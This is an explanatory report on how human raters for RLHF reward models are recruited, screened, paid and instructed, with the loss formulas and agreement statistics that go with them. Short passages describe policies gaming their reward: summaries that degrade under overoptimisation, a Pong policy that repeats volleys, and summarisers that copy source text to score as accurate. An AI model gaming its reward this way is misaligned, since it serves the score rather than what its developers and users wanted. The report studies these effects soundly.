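# Human raters for reward models: how they are recruited, selected and instructed, and what is reported about them

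## How human judgements become a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI system. It learns to score from the choices of people who compare two or more outputs for the same request and pick the one they think is best. Papers call these people labelers, annotators, contractors or crowdworkers; this report uses "rater" for all of them. Their recorded choices are called preference data. Once the reward model predicts these choices reasonably well, developers use its scores to train the policy, the model that produces the outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it as still the dominant way to fit a language model to people's preferences.

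People can often recognise a good result that they could not specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of teaching a robot to scramble an egg. An engineer would have to express "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough approximation often satisfies the formula without doing what anyone wanted. A person could instead watch two attempts and choose the better one. But reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying things and collecting reward, can take hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts, and paying someone to watch them all would cost too much. So the reward model learns from a small sample of human choices and replaces the rater for all other attempts.

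### From a comparison to a trained policy

Christiano and colleagues tried this on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a short description of each task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and pressed an arrow key for the better one. They could also declare a tie or answer "can't tell". The average choice took three to five seconds. While they worked, the policy kept acting and adjusting to earn more predicted reward, the software sent raters pairs of clips from that activity, and the reward model was refitted to the choices collected so far. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward function. The researchers also taught a hopping robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

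Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) then applied the method to a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models that summarise Reddit posts. The 2020 version works in batches. Researchers sample several summaries of a post, send pairs of them to raters, fit a reward model to the raters' choices, and train the policy on the reward model's scores. They can then repeat the process with summaries from the new policy. The reward model begins as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The dataset contained about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate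 human summaries.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from summaries to answering prompts from OpenAI's customers, and called the resulting model InstructGPT. They used two kinds of human data. For about 13,000 prompts, raters wrote answers themselves, called demonstrations, which the model learned to imitate. For about 33,000, raters ranked the model's own outputs, and these rankings trained the reward model. Another 31,000 prompts had no human labels; the policy answered them and the reward model scored the answers.

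A demonstration shows the model a good answer, while a preference shows only that one answer was judged better than another. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that every answer on the screen may have been wrong. Preferences also become outdated faster than demonstrations, which do not depend on what the model writes at the time. Lambert advises collecting preferences on outputs from the current family of models, since different models write differently.

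Some newer methods, most famously Direct Preference Optimization, train the policy directly on the preference data without a separate reward model, but the raters' job stays the same.

### The formula and the loss

Suppose a rater sees outputs A and B, and the reward model gives them the scores r(A) and r(B). The predicted probability that the rater picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

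This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. In the robot and Atari experiments, r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over every moment of a clip. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model gives one score to a whole summary.

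Only the difference between the scores matters. The formula reduces to P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so adding ten points to every output would change nothing. (Developers usually fix the zero point by hand. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0.)

Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until it assigns high probability to the choices that raters actually made. For a request x, Stiennon and colleagues minimise

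loss = − average of log σ( r(x, preferred output) − r(x, rejected output) )

The loss is close to zero when the preferred output has a much higher score, and it grows large when the model has confidently backed the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues' version has room for ties:

loss = − sum of [ μ(1) log P(1 over 2) + μ(2) log P(2 over 1) ]

Here μ(1) is 1 if the rater chose the first clip and 0 if the rater chose the second, and a tie gives each clip one half. Comparisons that the rater marked "can't tell" are left out of the data.

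If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 80%, which sets the gap between the scores at ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 99% majority gives about 4.6. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose A, which can differ a good deal from how much better A is. If every rater finds A slightly better, the split is 100 to 0 and the gap has no upper limit under the formula.

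Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on obvious comparisons. Under that assumption, the predicted probability cannot exceed 95%. The same 80% majority now implies a gap of ln 5, about 1.61, because part of the dissent counts as error.

In practice, researchers rarely ask many people to judge the same pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. A reward model therefore has to estimate the 80% from single judgements on many similar pairs.

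The formula also assumes that gaps between scores add up, which may not match raters' preferences. If 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the model has to predict that about 94% prefer A to C (multiplying odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1). If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits their preferences. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, reviews the conditions under which a single number can represent someone's preferences and concludes that essentially none hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during the work, depend on framing, can be circular, and combine several qualities into one.

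Raters can compare more than two outputs at once. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four and asked for the best, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Their formula divides exp(r) for the chosen output by the sum of exp(r) over all four. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine outputs, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as independent examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from one ranking together.

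### Training against the score

The policy now produces outputs, receives scores, and shifts towards whatever scores well. Left alone it would drift into kinds of text that the reward model never saw during training, where the scores mean little. Stiennon and colleagues, like Ziegler and colleagues before them, therefore subtract a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the price of moving away.

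Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of varying this penalty. They trained policies to optimise an earlier reward model by different amounts and had raters compare the results with the human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse, even though the reward model predicted otherwise. At the highest levels of optimisation, its predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Collecting new comparisons during training helps, because they cover the policy's recent behaviour. In one test with simulated raters, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, and on Pong the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same volley over and over.

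### How often raters agree

The usual first check on preference data is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people make the same choice. It means little unless it is compared with the rate expected by chance, which is 50% when two people pick at random between two options and 25% when they pick among four.

Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on about 60% of their four-way comparisons, and the researchers on the 2020 summarisation project agreed on 73% of their two-way comparisons. After a crude correction for chance, the two teams did equally well, on somewhat different tasks. With four options, 60% is 47% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and with two options, 73% is 46% of the way. (Statistics such as Cohen's kappa make this correction more carefully.) The hired raters' agreement with the researchers was quite different in the two projects. In 2019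 they matched the researchers on 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of summary comparisons, again with four options, while in 2020 they matched them on 77% of comparisons with two options.

A reward model can predict raters' choices more accurately than the raters agree with each other. If raters split 80 to 20 on a pair of responses, two raters drawn at random agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a randomly drawn rater 80% of the time. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The similarity of these two figures therefore doesn't show that the models had learned everything there was to learn.

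### What the loss leaves out

Each record that enters the loss consists of a request, some outputs and a choice. It omits who made the choice, what guidance that person had read, what was on the screen, and whether anyone checked the work. Coyne groups most of these matters under selection, instructions and validation, and adds aggregation, which is how to handle disagreement between raters who judge the same item. Developers settle all of this before the fitting starts, and their decisions don't change the mathematics.

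The instructions given to raters can greatly change the reward model, however. Christiano and colleagues had contractors judge the behaviour of a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, and told them to look first for a robot that was standing upright. The policy trained on the contractors' choices clearly outperformed policies trained on a simulated rater's choices, even though the simulated rater followed the task's true reward without error. The researchers attributed the difference to the instruction about standing upright.

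### Where human raters enter in 2026

Preference comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. In AI feedback, a model makes the choice in place of a human rater. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer against a known solution or run the code, so no preference judgement is needed. For open-ended tasks, many developers now use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model judges the response on each criterion and the verdicts combine into one reward, so the reward depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

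Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Human comparisons are still used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, says that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI has people it calls AI trainers to help test and improve its results.

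People also contribute to the newer methods, in less obvious ways. According to Lambert, much of the other spending on human data now goes to writing prompts and to tasks at the edge of what models can do. In *EnGRICH* (2026), people write critiques of model outputs, a model turns the critiques into rubrics, and a second model learns from these rubrics to write its own. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) withholds preference labels from both the rubric writer and the judge, then uses the labels to select the training examples whose scores agree with them. For *Rubricon* (2026), researchers trained a model on 1,204 health prompts with machine-written rubrics as the reward. To test whether it had improved, they scored its answers to 500 other prompts against rubrics written by human experts.

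Writing such criteria has become paid work on a large scale. A writer under the pseudonym Katya describes the work in 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Katya had lost work to ChatGPT and took a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data and says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Several hundred people on her project invented questions that a user might ask, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours. The client cancelled the project within days, and Mercor then offered her work closer to the older kind of rating, in which she would read conversations between a chatbot and real users and judge how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right.

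## Recruiting raters and testing them before hire

Developers find raters on freelancing sites, on crowd platforms that offer small paid tasks to anyone who signs up, and through vendors that hire and manage raters for them. The choice affects how much a developer can learn about its raters and how easily it can correct or replace them. Many developers also require candidates to pass a screening test before they start the paid rating work.

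### Contractors and vendors

The contractors in the 2017 robot and Atari experiments had no prior knowledge of the simulated environments or the algorithm. Each task needed between half an hour and five hours of rating, so a few people could do it. When the researchers ran short of time on two of the robot tasks, they did the rating themselves. With so few raters, one person's habits can affect the results. For example, the researchers traced the hopping robot's uneven progress to a contractor who had strayed from the usual rating schedule.

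The 2019 language-model experiments put a vendor, Scale AI, between the researchers and the raters. The researchers' software sent Scale a passage with four possible continuations or summaries and got back a number from 0 to 3. To explain what they wanted, the researchers wrote short instructions and supplied about 100 comparisons that they had made themselves. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted raters and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into the work of a larger group of freelancers and dropped the freelancers who did badly on them. Customers saw none of this. (The human labour behind the dataset was therefore greater than the number of comparisons suggests, since people also spent time on test items and on work that Scale threw away.)

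This arrangement made it hard to notice problems in time. The researchers compared their own choices with the hired raters' choices only afterwards, and found then how low the agreement was. Because the reward model was learning from new comparisons as they arrived, some of a poor rater's choices might already have gone into training by the time Scale identified that person.

Stiennon and colleagues kept much closer contact with their raters in 2020. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge, but all the raters worked on a website the researchers had built. Each rater had a separate profile, so the researchers could assign comparisons individually and track each rater's performance. Before recruiting a larger group, the researchers made many comparisons themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted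 the instructions.

The closer contact is a plausible reason why hired raters agreed with the researchers so much more in 2020 than in 2019, but the projects also differed in other ways. For example, working in batches in 2020 gave the researchers time to check the comparisons before training the reward model on them.

Two later OpenAI projects also combined freelancers with vendors. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI to train InstructGPT. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained WebGPT, a language model that searches the web and answers questions with references. They began with freelancers from Upwork and turned to a vendor, Surge AI, when they needed more data. The 10 Upwork contractors supplied about 25% of the data and the 46 from Surge AI about 75%.

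For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open models, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. Even at three minutes each, that comes to about 70,000 hours, or 35 years of full-time work for one person. A research team cannot talk through disagreements with a workforce of that size, so it depends on vendors to find suitable people. Meta's researchers found that models trained on demonstrations from different platforms and vendors performed markedly differently. The same may well be true of preference data, but their result doesn't show that.

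The same researchers got better results when they replaced millions of demonstrations from outside datasets with a much smaller set that their own vendors had collected to their specifications. They stopped collecting after 27,540 demonstrations. When they examined 180 examples by hand, the model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written, so they shifted more of the budget from having raters write answers to having them compare answers.

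### Crowd platforms

Developers who recruit on a crowd platform often know little about a worker beyond the platform's record. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the best-known platform, gives a "Master" qualification to workers with a strong record. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) recruited Masters based in the United States to hold conversations with Anthropic's models and choose between two responses at each turn. They also tried MTurk's general and international workers but thought the data considerably worse, so most of their raters came from the United States. They based this judgment on spot checks and did not study the difference systematically.

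Other projects combined several filters. For *Nano* (2022), which used human labels to steer a language model, the researchers required MTurk Masters in an English-speaking country with an approval rate of at least 90% and at least 50 approved tasks. They then picked workers according to how well they did on examples with known labels. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, recruited through a different platform, Prolific. They asked for native English speakers from the US, the UK or Canada who had at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rate above 99%. (HREF is a benchmark for testing how well models follow instructions. Its raters supplied no training data for a reward model, but they did the same kind of work, choosing the better of two responses.)

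An approval rate shows how often earlier clients accepted a person's work. Filtering by it helps exclude people who click at random or abandon tasks. But the earlier tasks may have had little in common with judging a chatbot's answer, so a high rate is weak evidence of good judgement. Researchers who use these filters therefore tend to add their own test.

Bai and colleagues later added Upwork to MTurk as a source of workers and kept using both. MTurk workers produced data much faster and accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

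### A few people supply most of the data

A few raters can supply much of a project's data. The five busiest of WebGPT's 56 contractors supplied about half of its data. Nakano and colleagues report that a comparison took around 10 minutes on average and a demonstration around 15. At those rates, the whole dataset took roughly 5,100 hours, and the five would have worked about 500 hours each, or three months full-time.

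Suppose each of these five supplied a tenth of the data and the other 51 shared the rest equally. Two judgements drawn at random would then come from the same person about 5.5% of the time, as if only 18 people had shared all the work equally. Because the loss does not depend on who made each choice, a bias toward long answers in one of the five would affect the reward model about ten times as much as the same bias in one of the 51.

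A pool is easier to vet when a few workers produce most of the data. Early in the project, Bai and colleagues noticed that roughly 20 MTurk workers had produced about 80% of their data, so they assessed only those workers. From this group they chose "select" workers, whom they kept on throughout the research. They also banned a small number of people whose data was very poor.

The pool did not stay fixed, however. Bai and colleagues think that the quality of their raters probably improved as the project went on. This complicates one of their own experiments, which tested whether it helps to keep retraining the models on fresh human data. The later data came from newer models and probably also from better raters, so either could explain an improvement. (They also ran a controlled comparison that held the size of the dataset fixed.)

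### Pay

Developers pay raters by the task or by the hour. Raters who earn a fixed sum per comparison make more money by working faster, even if that means skimming the answers. Hourly pay removes that incentive but gives raters a reason to work slowly. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour and kept only raters who met minimum standards for both speed and agreement with the researchers. Nakano and colleagues also paid by the hour, for work that involved checking an answer's claims against its references.

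Paying by the task can also reduce workers' hourly earnings if the task starts to take longer. Some of the models that Bai and colleagues used were slower because they generated several responses and showed the best ones. Workers pointed out that the conversations now took longer, and the researchers raised the rate.

The published pay rates are modest. In 2017 researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short Atari clips would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with the $25 they spent on computing for the same experiment. Workers on *Nano* received two cents per label, which the researchers estimated at $9.60 an hour, or one label every seven or eight seconds. Lyu and colleagues paid raters $16 an hour, and each judgement took about three minutes, so it cost about 80 cents.

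The hourly rate in HREF was less than twice the rate in *Nano*, but each judgement cost 40 times as much, mostly because it took longer. At $16 an hour, a ten-minute WebGPT comparison would cost about $2.70. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between many quick judgements and far fewer careful ones, and paying more for better-qualified people reduces the number further.

Most raters who answered surveys thought their pay was fair. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who responded to a voluntary survey, 17 agreed that they were paid fairly and the other two were neutral. The vast majority of WebGPT's respondents also agreed. But the WebGPT survey included only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, which left out anyone who quit during or shortly after the trial period. Those who quit probably included people who thought the pay was too low.

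### What the screening tests measure

The simplest way to test candidates is to have them do a sample of the job. Nakano and colleagues gave candidates a paid trial lasting a few hours and checked the results by hand. At ten minutes per comparison, three hours would produce about 18 comparisons, enough to see whether someone reads the references and follows the procedure. Stiennon and colleagues paid new raters to label a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons immediately told them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. This process trained candidates as much as it tested them, since they could improve before the researchers decided whom to keep.

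Agreement with the researchers was a natural standard for that project, because Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good. They hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves, so a rater who often disagreed with them was, by their definition, doing the job badly.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted something less straightforward. The customers' prompts sometimes touched on controversial subjects. The researchers looked for people who could recognise potentially harmful outputs and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They assessed candidates in four ways:

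- Candidates flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and outputs, where "sensitive" covered anything likely to cause strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content. The researchers had labelled the same items and measured the agreement.
- Candidates ranked several outputs for the same customer prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
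- Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for some nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
- Candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

For legal reasons, the researchers couldn't hire contractors on demographic criteria. Instead, they used the last question, which asked what candidates felt able to judge, to try to assemble a team that covered a broad range. This approach relies on candidates assessing their own abilities accurately.

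The cutoffs were 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers call these "soft" cutoffs and say that they made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results. A bar of 75% is higher than it sounds, given that the researchers on the 2020 summarisation project agreed with each other only 73% of the time. (The tasks differed, so this is only a rough guide.)

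Three of the four checks dealt with sensitive material, although raters marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content. Ranking outputs by overall quality was the check most like the rest of the job. The aims of the screening also conflict somewhat. People who see a text differently from the researchers because they belong to a different group may be the ones needed to spot what the researchers miss, but they will tend to score lower on agreement.

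Meta's tests for *Llama 2* were longer and had firmer pass marks. Candidates had to get through all four.

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three timed sections covering grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first section to continue, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
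| 3 | 31 questions that involved grading answers and ranking different answers to the same prompt | Agreement with the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 |
| 4 | Written responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

Three of the four tests involve writing. Meta used the same process to select people for several kinds of work, including writing demonstrations, and even those who made comparisons had to write the prompt first. The third test comes closest to measuring how someone will judge. Passing it requires a score of at least 27 out of 31, or 87%.

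That is well above the rate at which researchers usually agree on real comparisons. If a candidate had a 73% chance of agreeing with the Meta team on each question, independently of the others, the candidate would pass only about 5% of the time. Unless Meta was prepared to turn away nearly everyone, the questions were probably clearer than the average comparison. A developer can use a test of clear cases to identify people who have misunderstood the guidelines or aren't paying attention, but can't learn much from it about how candidates will handle close calls.

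Lyu and colleagues deliberately built their test from 10 pairs of responses that were easy to tell apart, and candidates had to get at least 9 right. They hired 16 of the 50 people who took it. Someone who guessed on every pair would pass about 1% of the time, so the test is good at excluding guessers. It is less good at separating careful people from fairly careful ones. A candidate who gets 80% of such pairs right would pass 38% of the time, and one who gets 90% right would fail about a quarter of the time.

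The real task was much harder than the test, on which all of these raters had scored at least 90%. Four raters judged each pair, and they could now declare a tie. On average, one rater's choice matched the most common choice of the other three 67% of the time, compared with 48% for picking at random.

Bai and colleagues assessed raters by the sophistication and variety of their dialogues with the model, because writing is easy to judge quickly. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges of the model's responses. They did not test agreement or filter anyone on the quality of their choices. They gave raters little guidance on what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one checked more thoroughly.

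Bai and colleagues later found that these raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which they call poor. The equivalent figures were 77% for Stiennon and colleagues and 74% for WebGPT. With two options, 63% is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while 77% is just over half. Some of the gap may come from a lack of guidance rather than from choosing raters by their writing, since Bai and colleagues largely left their raters to use their own intuitions, while the other two projects gave theirs detailed criteria. To test whether good writers make better raters, they would have had to compare good and poor writers doing the same task under the same instructions.

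Bai and colleagues tested the reward models trained on these raters' judgements on a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had written to represent helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The reward models did far better than ordinary language models. Data from a lightly screened pool can therefore be useful even when individual raters often disagree with the researchers, though different raters might have produced better results.

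### Whether selection changes the judgements

Ouyang and colleagues come closest to comparing screened raters with unscreened ones. They hired a second group from the same vendors, gave them no screening test, and used none of their judgements for training. The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the screened raters did. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters.

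The screening may still have been useful. GPT-3 was often so much worse at following instructions that almost any attentive person would have noticed, and the screening was meant to help with subtler cases, especially sensitive ones. The vendors may also have done some selection of their own before either group arrived. The higher agreement is also hard to interpret. A group can agree more because its members are more careful, or because they have similar backgrounds and miss the same things. If the screening found people who were alert to the concerns of different groups, it could even have lowered agreement.

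In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided their screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had been trained on. Accuracy was therefore 2.8 percentage points lower for new raters, even though everyone had passed the same screening. The experiment didn't include people who had failed the screening, so it doesn't show how much further accuracy would fall with them.

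Stiennon and colleagues tried removing raters' data after the work was done, and found that leaving out raters with lower agreement rates did not improve the reward model. On the hardest comparisons, the least proficient raters still agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time, so their choices contained some information, and removing them left the model with less to learn from. Because everyone in this pool had already passed the initial threshold, the result suggests that a developer gains little by being stricter with people who are already reasonably good, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of having a threshold at all.

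Many developers now want raters with professional knowledge, who should be able to catch errors that other people miss. Mercor, which hired the writer Katya, is one of the expert marketplaces that supply these raters. Developers can measure whether experts also choose differently from other people when they compare two answers.

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary raters' judgements were consistent with those of domain experts about 70% of the time. Using experts instead would therefore have changed a substantial share of the training data. Ratings from a system of several AI models were consistent with the experts' about 64% of the time.

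The 70% measures how often the raters and experts agreed, and it doesn't show which group was more accurate. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that the experts pick it 90% of the time and the raters 75% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Both groups will be right on 67.5% of pairs and both will be wrong on 2.5%, so they will agree on 70%. They would also agree on 70% if the raters were right 90% of the time and the experts 75%.

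What 70% agreement between raters and experts means also depends on how often experts agree with each other. If two experts made the same choice on 95% of items, 70% would mean that the raters were missing something experts reliably see. If two experts agreed on only 72%, the raters would be almost indistinguishable from another expert by this measure, much as the hired raters were from the researchers in the 2020 summarisation project.

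The AI system's lower score has the same weakness. Yan and colleagues found that its ratings differed more from the experts' than the human raters' did, which could mean that it made more mistakes. But human raters and experts may also share habits unrelated to quality, such as trusting an answer that sounds confident. If they do and the AI system doesn't, the human raters will look better than they are.

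To find out which group was right, a researcher needs evidence that comes from neither, such as a calculation that can be checked or a fact with a reliable source. The HREF results show where such evidence is most likely to be available. When raters compared answers for tasks involving numerical data or extracting information from a text, a single rater matched the most common choice of the others 74% of the time. The figure was 63% for brainstorming and 60% for open questions. The same screened pool did all of this work, so differences in recruitment can't explain the pattern. Lyu and colleagues think that people apply different standards to open-ended answers and weigh qualities such as detail and tone differently. An expert and an outsider who disagree about a brainstormed list may therefore both have understood it.

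## What the written instructions say and what they change

Developers write instructions to make raters' standards more similar. The instructions list the qualities that matter, often rank them, and sometimes specify how to judge difficult cases.

### Robots, games and summaries

Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and explained what that meant for each robot. For the hopping robot, the first priority was for its centre to move right, and moving left was worse than staying put. If two clips were roughly tied on that, contractors chose the one with the higher centre. For a robot arm that had to reach a red dot, contractors had to prefer an arm that stayed at a medium distance to one that was close for part of the clip and far away for the rest. Without that instruction, people could easily have chosen either clip.

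The Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes before rating it, because short clips are hard to follow for someone who has never played. The researchers gave them a list of good and bad events for each game and explained how to rate some unusual cases. For example, contractors had to treat a clip as average play if the player was already dead when it began, but a clip that might include the moment of death was "definitely bad". In both the robot and the Atari tasks, contractors had to judge only what happened within the clip.

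Ziegler and colleagues wrote a few lines of instructions for each task. They told raters that a good summary of a Reddit post is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the post. For news articles, they added that any quotation must appear word for word in the original. Raters also learned from comparisons that the researchers had labelled themselves, about 50 of them for the story-continuation tasks, so the researchers acknowledge that the written instructions don't completely define the task. Raters who study examples have to guess why one option won, and they may guess differently.

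Stiennon and colleagues gave raters six criteria for comparing summaries of Reddit posts and asked them to give more weight to those higher on the list:

1. Essence: the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: it is easy to read.
3. Accuracy: it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
5. Concision: it is short and to the point.
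6. Style: it sounds like the post.

The researchers also told raters that there were no fixed rules for trading one criterion against another, and that raters would learn how to do this through practice and feedback. Because accuracy came third, a clear summary that captured the essence of a post could beat a more accurate one. The researchers were stricter about accuracy in a separate task, in which raters scored single summaries from 1 to 7. If a summary included any statement that wasn't in the post, however small, its accuracy score could be at most 5. Raters on this task also received annotated examples and answers to common questions.

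When the researchers moved to news articles, they asked raters to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences ran. The human-written news summaries were originally bullet points, and raters would otherwise have marked them down for it.

### Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness

Customers can ask a chatbot for almost anything, not just summaries, so Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT's raters three broad criteria and illustrated each with examples. A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user phrased it badly, and doesn't ramble. A truthful output doesn't make things up or mislead. A harmless output doesn't denigrate people, encourage violence or give bad real-world advice.

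While raters were producing the training data, the researchers had them put helpfulness first. In the final evaluations, raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers say is what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from a different ranking of the criteria than the one raters used to judge the finished policy.

The researchers did this because putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. How much it should refuse depends on the product it is part of, and it might also have started refusing innocent requests. InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when the result could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The training priorities are a likely cause, but the researchers didn't train a second model under the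 opposite priorities to check.

Under the evaluation instructions, raters were normally to favour the more truthful and harmless output. They were to choose the more helpful one if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. If they were still unsure, they were to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

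Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate about how somebody would use the text. They replaced it with more concrete questions, such as whether the output contained violent content.

Bai and colleagues mostly let their raters decide what such terms meant, but made an exception for honesty. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. They think this explains why their models became somewhat more honest. But they didn't expect raters to do much fact-checking, and raters often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, even though they could have caught this in seconds by clicking the links.

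In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had broken individual rules. Coyne cites a rule against threatening statements and another against offering financial advice. Whether a reply offers financial advice is a much narrower question than whether it is harmful, so raters should find it easier to answer consistently. However, the answer doesn't show how serious the violation is, or whether a very helpful reply could make up for it.

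Developers can also keep the criteria separate and combine the results themselves. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, instructs raters to ignore safety entirely when scoring helpfulness. A detailed answer should get a relatively high score even if it raises ethical concerns, and a refusal with no explanation gets 0. A separate safety judgement covers the harm. When combining the scores, the developer, rather than the rater, decides how much danger a useful answer can justify.

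### The robot that learned to stand

Ant, a four-legged robot, learned better from contractors who judged first whether it was upright than from choices that followed the programmed reward exactly. The contractors used speed only to break ties, and if neither robot was upright, they preferred the one whose centre was higher.

The programmed reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but this was one term in a sum, so a robot that moved fast enough could make up for losing it. Under the contractors' instructions, a standing robot always beat a fallen one, however fast the fallen one moved. Christiano and colleagues describe the instruction as useful reward shaping, which means giving a system credit for intermediate steps, such as standing, that make the final goal, here running, easier to reach.

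The evidence for this explanation is limited. The result with human raters comes from a single training run, while the results with simulated raters are averages of five, and runs of this kind vary a good deal. The researchers say only that the instruction was "apparently" the reason. To confirm it, they would have needed a second group of contractors to rate the same robot without the rule about standing.

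Raters can also give this kind of help without being told to. In the driving game Enduro, the researchers told contractors to reward passing other cars, but contractors also tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The resulting policy outperformed one trained on the game's actual score, because a policy that tries random moves rarely passes a car.

### The summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policies copied from the source text. The one trained with 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Its copying was somewhat selective. Its summaries began with the first three words of the post 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay".

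One of the researchers' two explanations is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The original language model copied occasionally, its summaries were accurate when it did, and training reinforced the copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each policy on each dataset. For the copying policy, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. A policy first trained on human-written summaries copied much less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate.

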